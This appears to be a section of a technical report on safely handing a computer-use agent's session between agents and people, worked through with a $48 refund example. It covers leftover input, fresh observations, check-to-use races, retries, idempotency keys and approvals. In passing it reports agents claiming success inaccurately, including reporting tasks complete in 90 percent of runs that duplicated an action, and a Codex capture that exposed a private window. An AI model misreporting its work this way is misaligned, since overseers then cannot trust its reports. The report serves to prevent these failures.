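At the refund desk, the clerk might take the session back while a folder is resting on the Enter key. If the gate then stops blocking the clerk's keyboard, the repeating Enter reaches the form. An agent's harness can cause the same problem if it is still holding Shift from a task in another session. The gate should therefore refuse the transfer until all the new controller's keys and buttons are up, much as the proposed change to the consoles would have refused a transfer until the levers matched. With libei, the compositor ensures this for emulated devices by pausing them before the transfer, but it has to check the clerk's keyboard separately.

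A neutral position isn't always safe, though. The middle position was harmless for the camera but stopped the engine. Most keys should start "up", but a mouse button in the middle of a drag needs more care, because releasing it could drop the card on "Refunded".

### Waiting for effects in flight

After the other steps, only in-flight input remains. The harness can wait for its result, but it needs a time limit because the result may never arrive.

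The agent taking over should wait for evidence about each action separately. For example, a confirmation number for order 7315 is enough to show that the click on "Issue refund" worked, but the previous agent's own statement that it succeeded is not. H Company's agents report an outcome such as "success" or "partial" at the end of a session. The company describes this as the agent's self-assessment and advises developers to validate the answer themselves when the stakes are high.

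When the time limit passes, the harness should list the action's outcome as unknown, meaning that nobody has confirmed its effect or ruled it out. For the refund, the entry would give the order number, the amount, the time of the click and the last thing the page showed. It should also name what the action could still change, which here is the refund page, the order's record and the customer's money.

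The session is not strictly quiescent while that entry is open, but the late reply can't alter the spreadsheet, so the agent can work there if the other steps are complete. It must leave order 7315 alone until someone finds out what happened. In particular, it must not click "Issue refund" again just because the wait has ended.

The authority should keep this list with its record of ownership. If the harness keeps it only in the agent's conversation and the agent crashes, the next controller will find an idle session and an empty queue, with no way to know that a $48 refund may still go through.

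## What counts as a fresh observation

Once the earlier controllers' input can no longer change the refund form, the agent has to look at the form again before it acts. Even a screenshot from a second ago may not be fresh, because their input could have changed the form after it was taken.

An observation is fresh if the harness captured it from the right target after quiescence and it covers the facts the next action depends on. If the next action is to click "Issue refund" for order 7315, those facts include the order number, the amount, and whether anyone has already refunded the order.

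### Order matters more than age

Suppose the amount field contains 48 when the harness takes a screenshot. Half a second later, a final 8 from the script reaches the field and changes it to 488. If the agent reads the screenshot half a second after that, the screenshot is only one second old but shows the wrong amount. If the harness had waited for the final 8 before taking the screenshot, the amount shown would still be right a minute later, provided nothing else had changed the form. A rule that accepts only screenshots less than two seconds old would accept the wrong screenshot and reject the right one.

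An observation's age still matters for changes that don't come from an earlier controller. For example, the page may log the clerk out after ten minutes, so a long pause is a good reason to look again. But a screenshot that the harness took too early isn't fresh, even if only a short time has passed since then.

To apply this rule, the harness needs the capture time, which may be well before the picture arrived. Remote-desktop software typically sends the screen as compressed video. If the connection stalls, the harness may keep saving the last frame it received, each time with a new timestamp. It can test for a stall by making a harmless visible change after quiescence, such as scrolling the page by one line, and waiting for a frame that shows it. Moving the pointer is a poor test because some remote-desktop programs draw the pointer on the viewer's own computer.

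Old screenshots also remain in the model's conversation. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) describes a Huawei harness that keeps only the three latest screenshots and replaces each older one with a note that the screen may have changed. On 93 tasks that involved several applications, the score fell by 5.5 percentage points when the model kept every screenshot and by 6.6 when it kept only the latest. Both versions also lacked the harness's reminders about such things as unsaved work, so the experiment doesn't show how much the old screenshots hurt the score.

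In a takeover, the harness could also label each picture it takes with the current generation number. If the agent controls the form under generation 34, loses it to the clerk, and gets it back under generation 36, every picture labeled 34 is out of date.

### The right window, after it has loaded

A new screenshot can show the wrong page, as when Qwen3.8-Max captured Taobao's login page instead of the Amazon page. A harness can avoid this by capturing a named window or tab. In the openJiuwen team's design, an input action can specify its target window, and the harness sends the input only if it can bring that window to the front. It then takes a screenshot of the same window 0.8 seconds after the input and returns it.

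The observation has to include the order number as well as the amount, because the correct window may still be showing the wrong order. The form for order 7316 looks just like the form for 7315.

A page may also need more than 0.8 seconds to load. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found fixed waits ranging from 0 to 10 seconds after each action in the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. An agent can capture a half-loaded page if the wait is short, but a long wait wastes time and may cause the agent to miss a message that appears briefly.

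Waiting until the picture stops changing isn't enough either, because a page can pause while it loads. Suppose the shop's order page shows an empty refund history until the server's reply fills it in. An agent that looks during this pause could conclude that nobody has refunded order 7315 and send a second $48 refund.

Su and colleagues trained a small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to watch the screen for an agent. After an action, their software waits for the picture to stop changing much. The small model then estimates whether the page has settled or is still loading, and a time limit caps the wait. On 100 OSWorld tasks, this cut the time spent outside the main model's reasoning by 33 percent. The agent completed 68.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 66.3 percent without the watcher.

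The watcher's reading of the page is still inferred from pixels. For the refund history, the harness should wait for something that appears only after the server has replied, such as the words "No refunds for this order".

### What each kind of observation misses

Much of what the agent needs to know isn't on the screen. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) distinguishes what a desktop displays from an application's hidden state, such as its selection or unsaved changes, and from files and running processes. It notes that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar.

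| Observation | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Layout, images, and dialogs that cover the form | Other tabs, text outside the visible area, the clipboard, and whether a file has been saved |
| Accessibility tree | The names, values and states of controls, often even in a background window | Controls that the application doesn't describe, and much of what appears only as an image |
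| Page structure | Text and elements in the page, including parts outside the visible area | Dialogs outside the browser, and server changes that have not reached the page |
| Application or server query | The stored record, such as whether order 7315 has a refund | Unsaved text in the form, and requests that have not yet arrived |

The accessibility tree is often the best way to read the refund form, because a program can read the button's state and the field's contents from it directly. Zhou and colleagues note that a screenshot doesn't give a program a value it can test, so checking whether a button is enabled may take another call to the model. But they also found that the tree's size, stability and coverage vary between applications, so the harness may need a screenshot too.

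None of this shows whether the customer has already received the money. In *Screenshots Are Not State*, Abrich (2026) describes software that his company, OpenAdapt.AI, built to check an agent's work. He argues that a single screenshot cannot reveal a record in an unopened tab or a change another worker has just saved. The software can look for a confirmation on the same screen, reopen the saved record, read it from a separate browser session, or query the database where one is available.

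For order 7315, rereading the form would confirm the amount the agent is about to send. Reopening the order's page could show the refund the clerk issued from another computer. A database query would be even better evidence, but it could miss a refund request still on its way to the server.

Abrich had to correct one of his own results because missing coverage had largely caused it. In the first version of the paper, ordinary agents that resumed after a crash created duplicate records in 21 of 32 runs. The harness showed those agents form controls and links but not the page's text, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. When he repeated the test with the text and a memory of what each agent had seen, there were no duplicates in 32 runs, even without his software.

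A saved file can also differ from what its application displays. If the clerk has edited the list of approved refunds without saving it, the open spreadsheet may show $84 while the file on disk still contains $48. The openJiuwen team lets its agent read saved files from disk for this reason. The agent still has to find out which amount the manager approved.

Checking everything before every action would be expensive, and not only in time. If a check wrongly objects to 5 percent of harmless actions, Abrich calculates the chance of at least one false alarm in 25 actions as:

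1 − (1 − 0.05)^25 = 72.3%

He therefore concentrates the checks on the few actions that save, send or submit something. Even these limited checks can block a lot of correct work. In 52 runs on hospital administration tasks, his strictest setting reduced the share of runs in which the agent wrongly reported success from 61.5 to 1.9 percent. It also reduced the share that the agent completed correctly without asking a person, from 38.5 to 11.5 percent.

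Asking the clerk to approve moves between fields on the refund form would have little benefit, since a mistake there is easy to correct. It makes more sense to ask before the click that sends the money, though a clerk who gets too many needless questions may start approving them without reading.

### How well models notice what changed

A complete, accurate observation helps only if the model reads it correctly. Pillai and colleagues tested this on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using 2,013 examples from recordings of office work on Linux.

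In 463 of the examples, the model received three shuffled screenshots and had to put them in order. When all three came from the same recording, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at 65.1 percent. Random guessing would get 16.7 percent.

In 105 of these examples, one screenshot came from another recording, and the model had to find it without knowing whether there was one. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the unrelated screenshot 97.1 percent of the time, but it both identified it and put the other two in the right order only 51.4 percent of the time. A model may therefore be good at rejecting a screenshot from a different task and much worse at telling an older screenshot of the same task from a newer one. Mistaking an older screenshot for a newer one is more likely to matter in a takeover, because both show the same refund form.

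Some models also tended to accept the order in which they received the screenshots. Between 37.7 and 45.6 percent of the errors by two open models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, repeated that order. A harness shouldn't leave a model to work out which screenshot is the latest. It can label each one with its capture time and remove any that are known to be out of date.

The remaining 1,550 examples each showed the screen before and after a single action, and the model had to identify the action. The best model recovered typed text exactly 84.4 percent of the time. For shortcuts and other special keys, the best figure was 46.4 percent. An agent that tries to reconstruct the script's last keystrokes from two screenshots will therefore often be wrong, especially about a shortcut such as Ctrl+A.

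These results don't translate directly into a failure rate for takeovers. The shuffled screenshots could be minutes apart, which makes ordering them harder than comparing two recent captures. But human reviewers removed ambiguous examples, which are common on a live desktop. The models also date from July 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

Ordinary image-processing software can help the model see what changed. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a method that finds the changed regions, draws numbered red boxes around them, and marks where the agent clicked, so the model only has to interpret the differences. For the refund form, the harness should also give the model the values it read, because "amount changed from 48 to 488" is much harder to overlook than a third digit inside a red box.

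### The race between checking and using

Even a fresh, complete and correctly read observation can go out of date before the agent acts on it. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between a screenshot and the resulting action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks in an Ubuntu virtual machine. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The average is rough because the test covered only ten tasks and one model, but a clerk could easily press a key or a dialog could open within several seconds.

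Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, compare it with an old problem in file systems, where a program checks a file by name and then opens it by name. If someone makes the name refer to another file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. An agent's click can go wrong in the same way if the point it targets is on "Cancel" when the model looks at the screen but on "Issue refund" when the click arrives.

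In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) separated the effect of a changing screen from the effect of a response becoming outdated before the agent acts. The agent saw the same changing pictures on the same schedule in two conditions. In the first, a response that had been right remained acceptable until the agent acted, while in the second, the right response could expire or change. One agent's success rate fell from 96 percent in the first condition to 29 percent in the second, so the changing pictures alone didn't cause the drop.

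They also tested whether newer information could make an action succeed after the model had already planned it. In one task, the agent had to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds, Qwen3.8-27B never hit it when the harness aimed at the balloon's original position. When the harness updated the position just before sending the click, the model hit the balloon in all 100 trials at each of those speeds, without responding any faster.

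That works for a balloon because the agent wants to click it wherever it goes. It would be the wrong response to a changed amount on the refund form. If the form shows 488 just before the click, the harness should cancel it and find out why the amount changed.

Chen and Wang call an action "stale" if the agent didn't use newer information that was available before the harness committed to the action. They call it "invalidated" if it was right at that moment but a later change made it wrong. Looking again can prevent a stale action but can't repair an invalidated one, because the harness has already sent the click.

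### References to elements that have changed

An agent can depend less on screen positions by using an element reference, which identifies a particular button or field. If the "Issue refund" button moves down the page, the agent can still find it by its reference, but clicking the old coordinates would hit whatever took its place.

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents, including Browser-Use, WebVoyager, Agent-S and OpenAI's sample computer-use application, on nine test pages and five real websites. While the agent was planning, the pages moved or covered a control, changed a value such as a price, or let a one-time code or similar step expire. All ten agents failed on at least one of these kinds of change, and 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and page ended in a failure.

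All 15 successes came from three agents that acted on elements, when the page's layout changed. The action usually reached the intended element if it was still there, and otherwise usually failed without hitting something else. But all three agents failed when a value changed or expired. An agent told to buy a ticket for at most $600 could still press the right "Buy" button after the price had risen from $500 to $700.

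Reading the page's structure didn't help an agent that then clicked by coordinates. Midscene worked this way and failed on every page.

A reference can also keep working after its meaning has changed. Suppose the shop's page reuses the same fields for each order, and the clerk moves on from order 7315 to 7316. The agent's reference to the amount field may still work, but the field now belongs to another customer's order. Zhou and colleagues' harness accepts only references from observations that the model has received or that a program has just made, but even a valid reference doesn't guarantee that the interface is unchanged.

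*Reactive Perception Graph*, a design note for an open-source project, proposes treating everything the agent has seen as provisional. If a relevant window changes, the software marks the earlier observation as stale, and it checks the target again before acting. The project has not yet measured how often this prevents mistakes. For the refund form, the check would have to include the order number, because the order can change while the window and field stay the same.

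### Checking again just before the action

Xu tested a check that runs right before a click. The harness takes a second screenshot and compares it with the one the model used, first in a 160-pixel square around the click and then across the rest of the screen. It also compares the lists of open windows. If it finds a suspicious difference, it drops the action.

In 180 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, another program changed what was visible on the desktop after the first screenshot, for example by putting a window over the agent's target. The check stopped the agent's action every time, always because of the pixel comparisons. In 30 trials without interference, the check raised no false alarms. It took less than a tenth of a second. Xu got nearly the same results with GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus.

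The check stopped just one of the 45 trials in which the interference changed how a web page would respond to a click but not how the page looked. It stopped that trial only because an unrelated animation had altered the picture.

The perfect scores also don't show that the check would work on the refund desk's computer. The check drops an action if more than 0.2 percent of the pixels outside the square have changed noticeably, which is about 4,100 pixels on the screen that Xu used. A clerk writing an email in another window could exceed that limit and stop the agent repeatedly. But a stray 8 in the amount field might change only about 150 pixels. If the field is more than 80 pixels from the "Issue refund" button, the 8 is also outside the square, and the check could let the agent send $488. This is an estimate from the check's settings, and Xu did not test such a case.

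Jiang and colleagues' check monitors the web page while the model plans, using functions built into the browser to record changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If it has recorded any changes by the time the agent is ready to act, the harness drops the action and alerts the user.

They added this check to OpenAI's sample application and ran each of the 14 pages ten times. The application failed on every page at least once without the check. Adding it stopped the failures they were testing for and made each step less than 0.05 seconds longer. Warning the model in its instructions to watch for page changes made no measurable difference, because the model could still act on an old observation.

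Even this check might miss the 8. When someone types into an ordinary web form, the browser normally updates the field's current value without changing the page's structure, so the function that watches the structure doesn't report it. The harness should therefore read the order number and amount directly just before the click, in addition to any general check for changes. A general check can also stop an action unnecessarily, for example when an unrelated advertisement rotates.

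A more recent system by Su and colleagues also checks earlier. Its watcher can interrupt the main model when a dialog or an error appears, so the model doesn't spend several more seconds planning for a screen that no longer exists. It can also cancel an action whose target has disappeared. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, the whole system raised the success rate of the larger of two agent models from 39.5 to 44.2 percent.

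### What would close the gap

A check just before the action shortens the race window but doesn't eliminate it. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between their last check and the action. If planning takes ten seconds, the check makes the window about 77 times shorter. They argue that an attacker would find such a short gap hard to hit, but across thousands of refunds, a stray 8 may arrive during it by chance.

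To close the gap, the software that carries out the action must check the condition in the same operation, just as the input gate must check a generation number and pass on the input in a single step.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a condition, such as that the button's identity and position and selected details of the page are unchanged. The browser would perform the click only if the condition still held. Or it could briefly freeze the relevant part of the page. They note that browsers currently offer neither as a general feature.

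A harness can do something similar where it controls what leaves the browser. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a system that records the recipient and amount that a person approved. Just before the browser sends the request, the system compares those values with the ones in the request. If the manager approved $48 and the stray 8 changed the form after the last look, this check would find 488 in the outgoing request and could stop it.

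It would not stop a second refund of the correct amount. If the clerk refunded order 7315 from another computer a moment earlier, the agent's request for $48 would still match what the manager approved. Only the shop's server can prevent this, by checking that the order has not already been refunded. The server has to make that check and record the refund in a single transaction, because otherwise two requests could both pass the check before either refund is recorded.

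Combining a check with an action inside one of the agent's own tools doesn't necessarily achieve this, because the tool can still read the order and submit the refund as two separate operations, and the clerk can act between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on an earlier benchmark of 66 tasks for tool-using agents. Rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and merged tools together reduced the share of runs with a check-to-use flaw from 12 to 8 percent.

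If the shop's server doesn't check for an earlier refund, the harness can read the order's record and the form's values as late as possible before the click, and the input gate can keep other controllers out of the form until the click has gone through. The gate doesn't cover the clerk's other computer, so the manager would also have to make sure that nobody is working on order 7315 there.

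## Resuming the task after control has changed hands

After a fresh observation, the agent knows what the refund form contains, but it still has to decide what to do next. Its old plan may begin with steps someone else has already taken or end with a refund nobody wants anymore.

### Four conditions for continuing

An agent can resume its old task only if four conditions hold, and any one of them can fail on its own.

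| Condition | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|
| The session is still open | The browser closed while the clerk was at lunch, so the form the agent remembers is gone |
| The agent's memory is intact | The form is open, but a restarted agent doesn't know that it already clicked "Issue refund" |
| The agent may send input | The clerk still owns the session |
| The old plan still fits | The clerk has already refunded order 7315 |

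Restoring an agent's conversation history does not reconnect it to the browser or desktop it was using. OpenAI's sample program for computer use keeps two identifiers, one that continues the conversation with the model and a session identifier that selects the browser or desktop. The program creates a new session identifier each time it starts. If a developer restarts it and restores only the conversation, the model's next action may be a click on "Issue refund" in a browser that has just opened on a blank page.

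Restoring only the browser is more dangerous because the form looks ready to submit and the model has no record that it already clicked the button.

The authority's ownership record shows whether the agent may send input. Finding out whether the old plan still fits takes more work.

### Sorting the remaining steps

Reconciliation means comparing the plan with the present state. The agent starts with what the task requires, what it can observe now, and which earlier actions have unknown outcomes. It then classifies each remaining step as done, still needed, obsolete or undecidable.

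The requirements should describe results, such as "order 7315 has exactly one refund, of $48". If a requirement is an action instead, such as "click 'Issue refund'", a refund that the clerk issued from another computer won't satisfy it, and the agent will issue a second one.

Suppose an earlier agent filled in the form correctly, clicked "Issue refund" at 10:00:00, and crashed. A new agent takes over at 10:00:40. The form is still on the screen with no confirmation, and the order's page shows "No refunds for this order". The new agent could sort the plan like this:

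| Step | What the agent finds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Close the notice about a saved address | The notice has gone | Obsolete |
| Fill in the form for order 7315 | All three fields are correct | Done |
| Refund $48 on order 7315 | A logged click, no confirmation, no refund on record | Undecidable |
| Mark order 7315 as refunded in the list | No mark | Undecidable until someone settles the refund |
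| Refund order 7316 | No refund and no earlier attempt | Still needed |

The agent can start on order 7316 in another tab, leaving the first page open in case the confirmation arrives. It should mark order 7315 as "refund uncertain", because the next person to read the list may issue the refund again if the entry is blank.

Some systems reconcile by editing the plan. *Plover* (2026) describes an agent interface that keeps the steps already taken as a fixed history and changes only the remaining steps. This prevents the agent from starting over, but the history would show only that "Issue refund" was clicked, not whether the customer got the money.

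### Desired and observed state

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, propose putting results at the center instead. Their prototype, TaskVM, records the desired state, the facts that must stay unchanged, and the state that the applications currently show. It accepts a task as complete only under this condition, where ⊨ means "satisfies":

(S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)

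For the refund, the desired state is one $48 refund on order 7315. The facts to preserve might include the refunds on every other order. Changing a desired value in TaskVM doesn't change the observed value beside it until a new screenshot shows that the application has changed. A separate verifier reads that screenshot, so the agent that did the work doesn't also approve it.

TaskVM's verifier also looks for evidence that the change took place, so that an agent can't claim credit for something that was already true. That rule would need an exception in a takeover. If the clerk has already issued the refund, the agent should accept that result even though the agent did nothing to produce it.

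Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol throughout. TaskVM met every requirement on 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. The three-task lead over the direct agent could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long. TaskVM also restored an earlier state in four of six trials. The other agents failed in all eight of their restoration trials, but they had no command for restoring an earlier state.

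In a second study, 37 people supervised recorded agent work through both TaskVM and a chat interface. They rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. But with each interface, 18 of the 35 scored corrections they made were right by the end of the task. The study is decent evidence that people feel more in control when they can see desired and observed values side by side, but little evidence that they recover better.

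TaskVM also can't confirm whether the refund on order 7315 went through, because its models receive only what a person could see on the screen and can't query the shop's database directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a screen showing a changed booking doesn't prove that the airline processed a refund. They also class completed payments as irreversible, so the agent can't count on undoing a second refund if it tries again.

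### Clicking again, checking or waiting

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that a reading like "No refunds for this order" fits three different histories. The table applies this analysis to the refund and gives the total the customer receives.

| What happened to the first request | Click again | Repeat with the original key | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and can't take effect later | $48 | $48 | $0 |
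| It is still on its way | $96 | $48 | $48 |
| The server issued the refund, but the record lags | $96 | $48 | $48 |

The key is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server ignore a repeat of the same request. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if a key protects it or if every history that fits the evidence is harmless:

retry is justified = protected by the original key ∨ (for every possible history: the first attempt has ended ∧ it had no effect)

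By this rule, clicking again at 10:00:40 is a mistake even if it happens to produce a single refund.

Checking the records before repeating a request helps a good deal when the service has already acted and only its reply was lost, but hardly at all when the request is still in transit. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated tasks with nine models, making requests to services fail in different ways. When the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before repeating the request, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of cases. When the request was still in transit and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models duplicated it in 56 percent of cases, typically because they checked the records, found nothing and sent the request again.

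Li proves that no amount of checking can prevent a retried request from taking effect twice unless there is a limit on how late a request can take effect. An agent that always finishes the task within ten minutes when its first request is lost must send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is only delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen had the request been lost, until the request arrives. It therefore sends the second request, and both take effect.

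If there is a known limit, the agent can wait. Let Δ be the longest time after the click that the request can take effect, and λ the longest delay before the record shows it. A reading is reliable from this time on:

t_click + Δ + λ

If the old agent clicked at 10:00:00, the shop's server abandons requests after 60 seconds, and its records lag by up to 30 seconds, the new agent can trust "No refunds for this order" if it sees it at 10:01:30 or later. The new agent needs the click time to work this out, which is one reason to keep that time in the list of unknown outcomes.

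In Li's tests, when the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds produced exactly one action in 99 percent of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour produced exactly one action only 84 percent of the time. An agent can't tell from an ordinary refund form which of these situations it is in.

A local timeout only limits how long the client waits for a script. For example, OpenAI's recipes for connecting agents to browsers and desktops include an adapter that stops waiting after 30 seconds, but the script may still be running, and its next line may click "Issue refund".

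### Asking someone who can find out

When a service in Li's tests had no record to check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87 percent of the cases where the request had taken effect or was going to. They duplicated 13 percent of those actions, compared with 28 to 31 percent when they could check a record. A record that couldn't show delayed requests led to more duplicates than having no record, because the agents trusted it.

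Li's simulated operator always knew the truth and answered after 15 simulated minutes, but the clerk may see only the same order page as the agent. The agent should therefore ask a specific question, such as whether the payment provider's account shows a $48 refund for order 7315. If it asks "did the refund work?", the clerk may just look at the page and say no.

A harness can also make a model less likely to ask the operator. When Li's harness included a notice that it would check the records before allowing any repeat, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3 percent of the delayed-request cases, down from 12 percent, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent. The promised check couldn't detect requests in transit either.

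The earlier agent's final report is a poor substitute for any of this. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs that produced a duplicate.

Li's agents called services directly instead of clicking on forms, so the percentages may not apply to computer use. The simulated refund was also harmless to repeat. If the shop's server similarly refuses a second refund on the same order, clicking again is safe, but the agent has to know this beforehand because it can't learn it from the button.

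### Idempotency keys that survive a takeover

Keys worked much better than waiting. When Li allowed a key on every action, the models used them without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 repeats that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate, compared with 68 percent of the 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key. The key has to be on the first request, so an agent that takes over can't protect requests already sent without one.

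A takeover can also remove existing protection against duplicate requests. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a method that computes each idempotency key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. This prevents duplicates when an agent retries its own request within the same time block. An agent that takes over has a different identity, so if it retries a refund, it computes a different key and the server treats the request as a new refund.

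*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected inputs, so a successor could reproduce it. By default, repeating a request within 24 hours returns the first result. If the shop selected only the order number and amount, however, the server would also ignore a legitimate second $48 refund for another damaged item in the same order. And if the first agent crashed on Friday, the key would no longer prevent a duplicate refund when its successor retried on Monday.

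A safer design creates one key when the manager approves the refund and stores it with the ownership record. The harness should attach the key, because a model may pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and clear rules, and it used the key correctly in all 40 trials. When the prompt also offered an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in 10 trials, used the invalid one in 11, and left the other 19 unresolved. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time, so the weakness may be specific to Luna. However, a log inherited from a crashed agent could easily contain several keys.

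An agent that clicks on a form usually can't attach a key itself. The shop's page would have to do it, for example by creating a key when the form loads. Clicking again on that page would then be safe, but reloading the form would create a new key and remove the protection, which is another reason to leave the old page open.

Even a perfect key identifies only repeats of the same request. If the clerk issues a refund from another computer, that request has its own key, so the server still has to check for an earlier refund.

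### What handoff products give back

Several products let a person take over a session from an agent and then return it. The agent can conclude more from some products' signals than from others'.

Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026) announced a way for an automated browser to get human help at obstacles such as login pages. According to Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the script sends the person a link to the live browser and waits for a completion event, which occurs when the person selects "Done" or "Failed" or when time runs out. In Cloudflare's sample code, the script treats "Done" as proof of a successful login and goes straight to the account's settings page.

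Cloudflare also shows a manual method where the script waits for a username that appears in the page's code only after login. This verifies the login, but the person may still be using the browser when the script continues. Requiring both the "Done" signal and the username would be safer.

Browser Use, a service that runs browser agents, ends the agent's run before the person takes over. A setting keeps the browser open for a fixed time, 15 minutes in the service's example, so that a follow-up run can continue on the same page. A "browser.reattached" event confirms that the new run has the old browser. Without this setting, the browser stops about two minutes after the run ends. A follow-up run after that keeps the conversation history but starts in a fresh browser, without anything the person did on the page.

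Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* returns the most information. Until the person releases control, it records their clicks, drags, scrolling and typing in the same format as the agent's own actions, with screenshots. This record is much more useful for reconciliation than a "Done", though it wouldn't show why a clerk changed 48 to 40. Bytebot also has a separate Desktop tab where it records nothing, so even a complete takeover log can miss a change made there.

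In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person may never touch the session. A preview feature emails a question to a reviewer, who types an answer or a yes or no. The run stays paused until the reviewer responds and stops if nobody answers in time. In Warp, the only signal to resume is the click that hands back the terminal.

| Product | What its signal shows | What remains unverified |
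|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Someone ended the handoff, or the time ran out | Whether the work is right and, after a timeout, whether the person is still typing |
| Browser Use | The follow-up run has the same browser | Whether the person has finished, and whether anyone is still using the live link |
| Bytebot | The person released control after sending the logged input | The reasons for it, its effects on the server, and any work in the Desktop tab |
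| Copilot Studio | A reviewer answered the question | Whether the reviewer looked at the session, and whether it still matches the question |
| Warp | The person returned the terminal | Half-typed commands, and what the person's commands changed elsewhere |

None of these signals shows that the person's last input has taken effect. If the clerk clicks "Issue refund" and then "Done", the agent gets the browser back while the refund is still in flight.

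### Permission to continue

When the agent reconciles the form with its instructions, it can undo a change that someone made on purpose. Suppose the clerk takes over, agrees with the customer to keep an $8 delivery charge, changes the amount from $48 to $40, and hands the form back. The manager's list still has $48, so the agent might "correct" the amount.

TaskVM presents outside changes as conflicts for the user to resolve instead of overwriting them, which is the right default here. The gate's record helps the agent decide which differences to raise. The agent can remove an extra 8 that came from the script's old input. If the clerk typed the 40, the agent should ask the clerk about it, and perhaps also the manager, who approved a different amount.

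The manager's original instruction may not be enough permission for the final click either. OpenAI's recipes advise developers to ask the user immediately before a financial transaction, though earlier approval can cover actions such as logging in to a requested site. A model's request to act doesn't count as the user's permission. If the user refuses, the application has to report to the model which actions ran and which didn't. Otherwise, the model may choose its next step as if the refund had been issued.

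If the outcome of the first click is unknown, a second click needs its own approval because it could refund another $48. The approval request should state that risk, since a clerk who reads only "Refund $48 on order 7315?" may approve it without knowing about the first attempt.

An approval can remain in effect after the situation in which it was given has changed. Under one of Warp's settings, once a person approves the agent's first input to a running program, Warp allows all the agent's later input to that program. If the clerk takes over a database shell, connects it to the live customer records and hands it back, the earlier approval may still apply. A harness could avoid this by attaching the generation number to each approval, so that the approval lapses when control changes hands.

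The person may also not want the agent to continue. "Done" can mean "I've logged in, carry on" or "I've issued the refund myself". Separate buttons for continuing, finishing and stopping would remove the ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

If nobody responds, the agent should stay stopped. Copilot Studio ends the run, and Bytebot leaves the task stuck in takeover mode if the person closes the task page without releasing control. A stuck task is inconvenient, but it doesn't send money. Microsoft also warns that the model determines when to request a review and may fail to request one. For refunds, the harness should request a review every time, regardless of whether the model does.

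### Passwords and private windows

Recording what a person does during a takeover makes reconciliation easier, but it can also capture a password. Bytebot takes screenshots of every action during a takeover, so it warns people not to enter anything they don't want in them and suggests logging in through the Desktop tab, which isn't recorded. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent captures no screenshots while a person controls its browser. When the person hands back control, the agent tries to continue from its earlier state, and it may have to set up the run again.

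If the harness doesn't record what the clerk types, it can still note when the clerk had control, for example from 10:05 to 10:09. The agent then has to treat every field as possibly changed and reread the whole form. For a refund form, this takes a few seconds, which seems worthwhile to keep the clerk's password out of a log.

A more selective approach handles the login separately from the rest of the takeover. Notebookcheck describes a form that sends the username and password a ChatGPT user enters directly to the remote browser. Reviewers in Copilot Studio have no such protection. Microsoft tells them not to include passwords or card numbers in their answers, because the answers may remain in logs and other authorized users may be able to read them.

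Private information can also leak after the person has finished. The agent's first step on resuming is usually to take a screenshot, which may include whatever the clerk left open. In *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, one Codex user reports that in June 2026 the tool for capturing a page timed out and Codex captured the entire desktop instead, including a private browser window. If the harness can't capture the refund window, it should report an error rather than capture the whole screen. It should also clear the clipboard, in case the clerk copied a password and the agent later pastes it into the reason field.

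Logging in to help an agent can give it more access than the person intended. OpenAI says ChatGPT agent's cookies persist across sessions, so the agent may still have access to an account after the person who logged in has left. Signing out ends that access, but it may also remove the page where the confirmation for order 7315 could appear. Before signing out, the harness should record that the order's outcome is unknown and give the clerk the order number and the time of the click so that someone can follow up.

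## The whole takeover procedure, worked through and tested

The rules for ownership, leftover input, observation and resumption together form a state machine, which lists the states a session can be in and the rules for moving between them. The version below is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Seven states

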